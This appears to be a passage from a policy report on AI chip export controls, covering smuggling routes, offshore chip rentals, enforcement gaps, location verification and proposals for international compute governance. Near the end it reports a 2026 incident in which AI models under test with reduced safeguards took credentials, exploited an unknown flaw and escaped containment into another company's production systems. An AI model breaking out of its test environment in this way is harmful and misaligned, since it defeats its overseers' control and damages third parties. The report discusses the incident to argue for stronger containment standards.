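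A country tier doesn't catch this because the only export is a chip sold to a Malaysian company for use in Malaysia, and every statement on the export papers can be true. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, with demand far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

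Buying through a foreign subsidiary is harder, because the licence requirement has followed the ultimate parent company since October 2023. But a subsidiary could still rent chips and hide who owned it. Fudzilla, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes a Chinese developer that first rented from a Malaysian data centre through a Singapore subsidiary. When Nvidia tightened its audits, the data centre's operator asked for a local customer, so the developer set up a Kuala Lumpur company with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. To find out who was using the chips, a supplier would have had to trace the ownership through a third country.

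The best-measured rental is ByteDance's. The Chinese owner of TikTok planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, in a project worth $2.5 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. In the units of the American rules:

36,000 × 36,000 = about 1.3 billion TPP

That equals about 82,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for all of Malaysia over three years and more than 100 times the amount that now triggers the November 2026 licence requirement for data centres. At 40% of its rated speed, the cluster could perform 10²⁶ training operations in about 36 days.

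The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba, like ByteDance, seemed to have relied mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia to train its most advanced models. BIS could have restricted such rentals by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but had not done so by May 2026.

A 2026 blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. These are bounds on what is possible, and the true figure is unknown. The lower bound is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling, which suggests that renting may matter at least as much as smuggling.

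### What enforcement takes

Officials need different information at each grade of the current system, and evaders have found ways to deny it to them.

| Grade | What officials need to know | Known way round |
|---|---|---|
| No licence, as for Poland | Whether a data centre rents heavily to Chinese companies | A local company that hides the real customer |
| Case-by-case review, as for Malaysia | Whether the chips will stay, and who will use them | False statements before delivery, dummy servers afterwards |
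| Presumption of denial, as for most chips bound for China | Whether chips are arriving through other countries | Mislabelled shipments and chains of brokers |

BIS knows least about buyers in the most lenient grade, because they never apply for anything. CNAS proposes that exporters notify BIS whenever they ship controlled chips or transfer ownership of them, even when no licence is required. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that the government cannot know how China uses rented computing power, or enforce existing rules, unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

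Inspections after delivery help only if the inspector can tell one server from another. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes acting before delivery, by certifying distributors and requiring exporters to use approved shipping companies that report to BIS.

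BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for its work on all dual-use items, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. Its enforcement budget was only about $55 million. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. In the same study, it argues that more enforcement could pay for itself, since several 2024 cases could each have brought a fine of more than $200 million.

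In Southeast Asia, the most exposed region, BIS also depends on governments with their own laws and priorities. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". Singapore can prosecute a company for lying to a supplier or to customs, which is why Li Ming faces a charge of fraud, but a buyer who didn't lie there might not have broken Singaporean law.

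Malaysia has gone further. In March 2025 the United States asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), and four months later it introduced its own export permit. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, listed in the paperwork as computer parts (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). The shipment was worth about $13 million, or 0.4% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for the two previous years.

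### Proving where a chip is

Location verification would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. It would use the signal timing that BIS suggested to validated end users under the Diffusion Rule. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

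Greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 km from the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Someone cheating can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed one up. The secret key stops another machine from answering in the chip's place, as long as nobody can extract the key.

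The test is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so ordinary network delays could hide the difference between a chip in Hanoi and one in China. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, but BIS could then ask the registered owner why it stopped responding and find out which exporter sold it.

CNAS argues that companies could add such checks through software and that BIS could require them now as a condition of an export licence. The November 2026 rule gives BIS more opportunity to do this, because most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore need a licence again. American-owned data centres in those two countries and buyers in Poland need no licence, so covering them would take a new rule or an act of Congress. A bipartisan Senate bill of April 2025 would also pay people who report export violations.

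A chip's location does not show who is using it. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would pass every location check because they are in Malaysia, their documented location. Officials need information about customers and workloads to detect a rental.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI chips and rates how close each is to practical use. The easiest rely on records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Ansari rates customer identity checks as feasible in the near term, but weak against customers who split their work among several providers.

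Counting operations on the chip itself would be harder to evade, but it is much further off. The H100 already has counters for this, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to estimates that Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. Export controls assume that officials can verify who uses a chip and detect diversion, but the tools for doing so are either easy to evade or years away.

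### Would caps have limited the leak?

One argument for capping middle-tier countries is that a country cannot leak more chips than it receives. Megaspeed's record supports this. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for a country. Under the rule, a company of that size would have had to become a validated end user and account to BIS for its chips and customers. Buyers seem to have expected the caps to matter. In March 2025, two months before the rule was due to take effect, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.9 billion, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. American tariffs may explain some of that rush.

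But caps would have applied to each country separately, so smugglers could have switched countries. The basic allocations of some 150 middle-tier countries added up to more than 7 million H100s, over ten times Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. Smugglers could also have used the exception for small orders by buying through shell companies that hid their common owner. Caps would probably have stopped a single importer from losing 50,000 chips in one place, but they might not have reduced total smuggling much.

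Critics of caps say that honest buyers bear the burden while smugglers adapt. There is good evidence that smugglers adapt. They have moved from mislabelled boxes to dummy servers, and from foreign subsidiaries to local fronts. The claim about honest buyers is plausible but untested, because BIS never enforced the caps. Nvidia goes further and denies that smuggling is a significant problem, which is hard to reconcile with the indictments, even allowing for exaggeration.

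A broader objection is that chip controls fail whatever the tiers. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined AI models from the Chinese company Tencent. They could tell from its published training code that it had used a recent generation of Nvidia data-centre chips, but not which ones. They learned from Tencent's own documents that it had trained Hunyuan-Large, one of the best open models of late 2024, on H20s, which it could legally buy at the time, and had used controlled A100s and H100s for smaller projects.

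This evidence is too thin to support the paper's subtitle, which refers to the "futility" of such controls. Chinese companies could legally buy A100s until 2022, so Tencent's were not necessarily smuggled. The project with H100s used only eight of them. The paper also puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but it is about 15% in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Better software does get more out of weak chips, as the paper argues, but it also improves the performance of strong ones.

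Other evidence suggests that the controls have had some effect. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which may miss smuggled chips, and it leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese regulators have also contributed to the gap by blocking imports of chips that Washington had approved.

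Prices are mixed evidence of whether chips are scarce in China. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests scarcity, but the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The behaviour of the largest Chinese companies is clearer evidence that chips are harder to get there. ByteDance, for example, would have had little reason to put 36,000 B200s in Malaysia if it could have bought them as easily for a data centre at home.

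## Could supplier states agree on graded controls for frontier AI?

BIS needs help from governments such as Singapore's and Malaysia's to stop diversion, but those governments had no say in the American rules. The MTCR avoids part of this problem because its members agreed on the grades and enforce them through their own laws. Supplier states have begun to agree on which AI chips and chip-making machines to control. They have not agreed on country tiers, and agreement on controls for models is further off because Chinese companies now lead in open models.

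### Agreed grades and imposed grades

The MTCR's founders took about four years to agree on its two categories, which each member then applied through its own national rules. A German official who refused to license a rocket stage, for example, was applying a German rule. The United States wrote the Diffusion Rule alone, and put Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in the top tier without giving them a vote on it.

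Agreement among suppliers does not make a grade legitimate to buyers. The United States used a rule that India had no part in writing to block India's purchase of Soviet rocket engines. But agreement does affect how far suppliers cooperate. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) recounts that the Netherlands worked with the United States in 2019 and January 2023 to restrict sales of ASML's best machines to China. In October 2023 the United States extended the controls to two older generations on its own. This widened the controls at once but also led to calls for a common European policy that would make single countries harder to pressure.

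Grades that several states agree on last longer than grades one state sets alone. The missile regime's threshold of 500 kg and 300 km dates from 1987, while the United States abandoned its Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. The need for consensus protects a threshold from repeal but also makes it hard to revise. The United States failed to win agreement on large drones in more than two years of talks, then changed its own practice.

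Slow revision would do more harm to a chip control than to a missile control. If chip performance doubles every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, then over a negotiation as long as the MTCR's:

2^(4 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 7

Chips would be seven times as fast by the time the negotiators finished, whereas BIS can put a new threshold into force on the day of publication.

### Who would have to agree

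Only a few governments need to agree for chip controls to work. American companies design most AI chips and the software for designing them, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. The Dutch company ASML supplies chipmaking machines, Japan supplies other machines and materials, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear trade, where each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company.

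All five suppliers have close ties to the United States, but Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem. Most governments do not recognise it as a state. It belongs to neither the MTCR nor the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it can copy an agreed list into its own law but has no vote on what the list contains.

A global scheme would also need China. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. China makes its own AI chips and publishes capable models, so it could supply what other states refuse to export.

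### Consensus with Russia as a member

The obvious place to agree on chip grades is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps a common list of dual-use goods. Four of the five chip suppliers are among its 42 members, but Russia is also a member and can block any change to the list, because changes need consensus.

*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Russia used its veto to block several proposed additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. Members still agree on less contentious items. In 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement does not mention AI chips.

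The other members cannot easily remove Russia, since it would have to consent to its own expulsion. Russia values its seat for the status and for the chance to veto proposals that could harm its interests, according to an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024). It has also obstructed new members, according to a Montenegrin government document in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Moving AI chips to the MTCR would not help, because Russia has been a member since 1995 and that regime also works by consensus.

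### A grade that countries could earn

In September 2024 the United States tried to get around the veto by requiring a licence to export certain new technologies to any country, with an exception for exports to countries that adopted the same control themselves. The items included quantum computers, some chip-making equipment, metal 3D printers and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) states that controls are typically most effective when supplier countries adopt them together.

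The exception, called Implemented Export Controls, works item by item. A government writes an equivalent control into its own law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds the country to a public table for that item, and exporters can then ship the item there without applying for a license. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presented this as a benefit for countries that adopted equivalent controls. Japan qualified for several items within two weeks, and the Netherlands qualified in December.

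The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows the position on 2 December 2024:

| Item | Eligible countries besides the US | Japan | Netherlands | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gate-all-around transistor technology | 13 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
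| Metal 3D printers | 5 | No | Yes | No | No |

BIS still graded exports to countries outside the table by destination. EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* gives the review policy as a presumption of approval for Country Group A:1, a presumption of denial for D:1 and D:5, and case-by-case review for the rest. South Korea is in A:1, so without the exception its buyers faced some paperwork and waiting but probably lost few orders.

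This arrangement addresses the complaint Poland could make about the Diffusion Rule, because a government could see what it had to do to improve its grade and do so by changing its own law. But the United States still judged whether a partner's control was equivalent, and no partner could stop it from changing the terms.

The exception did not cover AI chips. BIS could apply the same idea to the five countries it now considers a diversion risk, for example by promising Malaysia an exemption once its permit system met a published standard. Under the November 2026 rule, officials instead weigh a country's export controls in each application, so Malaysian reform may help applicants but would not guarantee approval.

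### Europe adopts the American measure

The European Union has come closest to copying the American definition of a sensitive chip. Its common control list normally follows decisions of the international regimes, so a Russian veto in Wassenaar also blocked changes to the EU list. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a workaround that the European Commission proposed in a January 2024 white paper. Member states would accept the blocked controls as commitments among themselves, and the Commission would then add them to the list.

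The member states confirmed such commitments in May 2025, and that year's list included chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. They accepted further commitments in April 2026. Since 20 November 2026, the list has also covered data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. BIS uses the same density figure and the same lower TPP limit for its strictest class, but it controls any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

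| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Strictest US class | EU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| A100 | about 5,000 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes, since November 2026 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | No | No |
| Invented chip with an area of 1,000 mm² | 5,000 | 5.0 | Yes | No |

Only an unusual chip, such as the hypothetical one in the last row, falls on different sides of the two lines. The agreement may also spread to more states. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that Norway, a non-EU country, will copy the new list into its regulations. SIPRI also finds that a growing number of states are adopting the controls that Russia blocked.

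The EU has agreed on how to define the controlled items but not on the rest of a graded control. National authorities still issue the licences, and the EU list sets no common country tiers for AI chips, so France could refuse a sale that Germany would allow. European companies make few AI chips, so the list matters mainly for re-exports and chip-making machines. The EU first controlled chips by TPP about three years after the United States did.

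A newer group of supplier states has agreed to less. In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and several other countries signed the Pax Silica declaration, which concerns secure supply chains for AI but does not set out common export grades. Eleven months later, BIS named Singapore as one of five countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion.

### Would refused buyers turn to China?

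China sold armed drones to countries that could not buy American ones, which suggests that export controls only shift sales to a rival. That argument is weak for AI chips and much stronger for AI models.

China does not yet make enough good chips to replace American ones at scale. In June 2025 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, performed about 80% as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100:

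200,000 × 0.8 = 160,000 H100-equivalents

That is about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, or some 480,000 H100-equivalents. Even if Huawei met that plan, Chinese companies would want most of the chips themselves.

Exports of Huawei's AI chips have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of them, but her office withdrew the statement soon afterwards. Those chips, each counted as 80% of an H100, would have equalled about 2,400 H100s, or 3% of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Buyers also had to consider that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, as BIS had just warned.

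Chinese models are a better substitute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. In the British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, it scored 32% on a benchmark of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for the best earlier open model. In the simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. A buyer could therefore manage without American models for programming or translation, but would still get less help from Kimi K3 with the most dangerous cyber tasks.

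An open model still needs chips, though far fewer than training does. If each weight takes up half a byte, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 trillion bytes of memory just to be loaded. An H100 has 80 billion bytes:

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so at least 18 H100s

A buyer who is refused chips can rent or smuggle 18 of them much more easily than the 20,000 or so needed to train a frontier model in a few months.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical way to think about substitutes. The model gives each route to a capability, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, a yearly rate at which it succeeds. The rates of independent routes add up, so:

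Average wait in years = 1 ÷ (rate of route 1 + rate of route 2 + ...)

Suppose a buyer relying on smugglers has a rate of 0.5 per year and so waits two years on average. If a Chinese supplier adds a second route with the same rate, the average wait falls to one year. If that supplier can spare few chips and adds only 0.1, the wait is still about 20 months. The more a rival supplier can deliver, the more it weakens the control.

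Commey's main concern is that a restriction may delay people other than its targets. In his model's baseline, well-funded attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years, so restriction delays defenders longer. He chose those rates to explore the model and did not base them on measurements. He also does not conclude that developers should release everything. Opportunistic criminals may have no substitute, so release could help them most.

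China may also become a less willing supplier. In October 2026 its government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that China would prohibit 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The 14 include AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and large models trained on what China calls its "core data". Some AI tools for finding software flaws would need a licence.

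This proposal grades controls by item, with a stricter and a milder class, much as the MTCR does. Its focus on cyberattacks also overlaps with the reasons the US government gave for its June 2026 directive. That overlap could give the two countries something to negotiate about, but it is far from an agreement. Akin notes that the scope of the Chinese controls remains unsettled, so it is unclear how they would affect developers who publish their models' weights.

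### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a non-proliferation agreement for the most advanced chips. Its model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes suppliers of nuclear material and processing equipment require international safeguards in the receiving country. For AI, a new International AI Agency would set and check safety standards, and supplier states would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met them. Belfield envisages four stages:

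1. Suppliers give each chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a shared registry.
2. A chain of custody makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as location checks, limits on connecting chips together, or a processor that needs regular permission to keep the chip running.
4. Supplier states withhold advanced chips from countries that the agency has not found compliant.

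The first three stages would strengthen existing controls even if the fourth never came. Belfield says that a basic registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That now looks like too few, because the two largest alleged cases of diversion involved Supermicro and Megaspeed, which are not on the list. A registry that included every reseller would cover them, but officials would then have to check reports from the shell companies that smugglers use.

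The second stage fits the Megaspeed case better. Someone would have had to account for the 50,000 chips as soon as an auditor noticed they were missing. A digital identity inside the chip would also be harder to fake than the serial-number stickers that smugglers have copied onto other machines.

Limits on connecting chips have a poor record so far, since DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s despite their slowed connections. Belfield aims to stop large clusters altogether. A much tighter limit might do that, but it would also make the chips less useful to honest customers.

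The fourth stage depends on the most influential supplier putting safety first. Belfield expected the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent such conditions. The United States has since eased the UAE's access to chips, citing investment among other reasons, and agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for a share of the proceeds. A country that can obtain chips by investing in the United States has less reason to accept inspections.

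Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would divide countries into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those not, a common criticism of the nuclear treaty. He replies that any country could gain access by complying, whereas existing controls offered China no such path. His description of existing controls was largely true when he wrote. China has since obtained a path to the H200, but it does not depend on China's domestic AI safety standards.

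He also relies on chips becoming outdated quickly, so that a country cut off from new ones soon falls behind. This gives chip suppliers continuing influence, which missile suppliers lack once they have delivered a missile. But building the institutions would be slow. By his account, the International Atomic Energy Agency took 13 years after its founding to agree on an inspection model.

### A global regime with quotas

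*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding plan, meant to let governments halt the training of any model above an agreed size, including in the countries that supply the chips. An international council would draw up a list of controlled chips, sort buyers into classes and set the quantity each could buy. National authorities would issue the licences and tell one another about refusals, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do.

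The plan would also limit how many advanced chips the world makes. Governments would allocate production quotas to manufacturers, as the United States does for makers of controlled drugs and OPEC countries do for oil. Inspectors would compare factory output with a global registry, and chips could have built-in limits on how much training they perform.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ training operations as a possible first ceiling. If a quota alone had to stop a buyer from reaching it within a year, with chips running at 40% of their rated speed, the most it could allow would be:

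10²⁵ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 800 H100s

That is close to 760 H100s, the most a data centre can now use to serve Chinese companies without a licence. If it applied to everyone, such a quota would limit Microsoft to about as many chips as the United States lets a Chinese customer rent without permission. It would also shut down most commercial AI services, which need far more chips to run finished models. The plan therefore depends on controls inside the chips that can distinguish training from ordinary use, and no secure version of these exists yet.

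The political obstacle is larger. Production quotas would cost Taiwan and South Korea sales, and restrict American companies most because they buy most of the chips. MTCR members gave up comparatively little, since few exported large missiles. Each chip supplier would also gain by exceeding its quota while the others kept to theirs. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise that voluntary rules would fail under these incentives, and want a binding treaty with inspections, perhaps after a voluntary start.

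The three arrangements keep different parts of the MTCR:

| Feature of the MTCR | September 2024 exception | Secure Chips Agreement | Global compute regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers share a list of items | Yes, for the items each country adopts | Yes | Yes |
| National governments control exports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No tiers of destination | No | No, access depends on compliance | No, buyers have classes and quotas |
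| Members share refusals | Not a condition | Not a stated part | Yes |
| Special attention to means of production | Yes, for some machines and technology | Yes, for the most advanced equipment | Yes, plus limits on output |
| No international inspectors | Yes | No | No |

All three options abandon the MTCR's equal treatment of destinations. The September 2024 exception is the easiest to extend because it requires neither a new agency nor consensus. The Secure Chips Agreement offers more, since a country would earn access by making AI development safer, but only its first two stages look achievable soon. The global regime would require governments to accept limits on their own companies that no existing export control regime imposes.

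### Dangers inside a top-tier state

Export grades apply only to transfers. The MTCR restricts what France may sell abroad but not the missiles it builds for its own forces, and the Diffusion Rule let companies in the United States acquire any number of chips. An American laboratory could therefore develop and run a dangerous system at home without having to submit it for export review.

An incident in July 2026 shows the gap. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

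Country tiers would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not sent its chips or weights to an untrusted country. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that people at OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and that the models pursued their assigned goal by any available means. They reject the description of the models as having "gone rogue".

Belfield responds to this kind of problem by proposing to make access to chips conditional on safety standards at home as well as abroad. A company that wanted a large cluster would have to give the government a risk assessment before training, protect its models from theft, report how it used its data centres and submit to independent tests before release. A company that refused could not accumulate the chips. The MTCR is a modest precedent, since US policy has required some countries to give up their large missiles to join.

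To prevent a repeat of the July incident, the conditions would have to go beyond Belfield's list. Tests before release come too late when the danger arises during the tests, and security against theft does not necessarily stop a model from breaking out. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the release of models and too little on how companies deploy and contain them. A useful standard would therefore require outsiders to check the test environment before a laboratory turns off a model's safeguards.

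The United States can impose the conditions on a data centre in Malaysia by threatening to withhold chips. In principle, the Netherlands or Taiwan could make similar demands of American laboratories, because both control steps in making the chips. One of the hardware features in Belfield's third stage would let several parties jointly approve a large training run, each with a veto. But the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on American protection, and the United States has little reason to let an ally veto American companies' training runs, so in practice the conditions on American laboratories would have to come from American domestic law.
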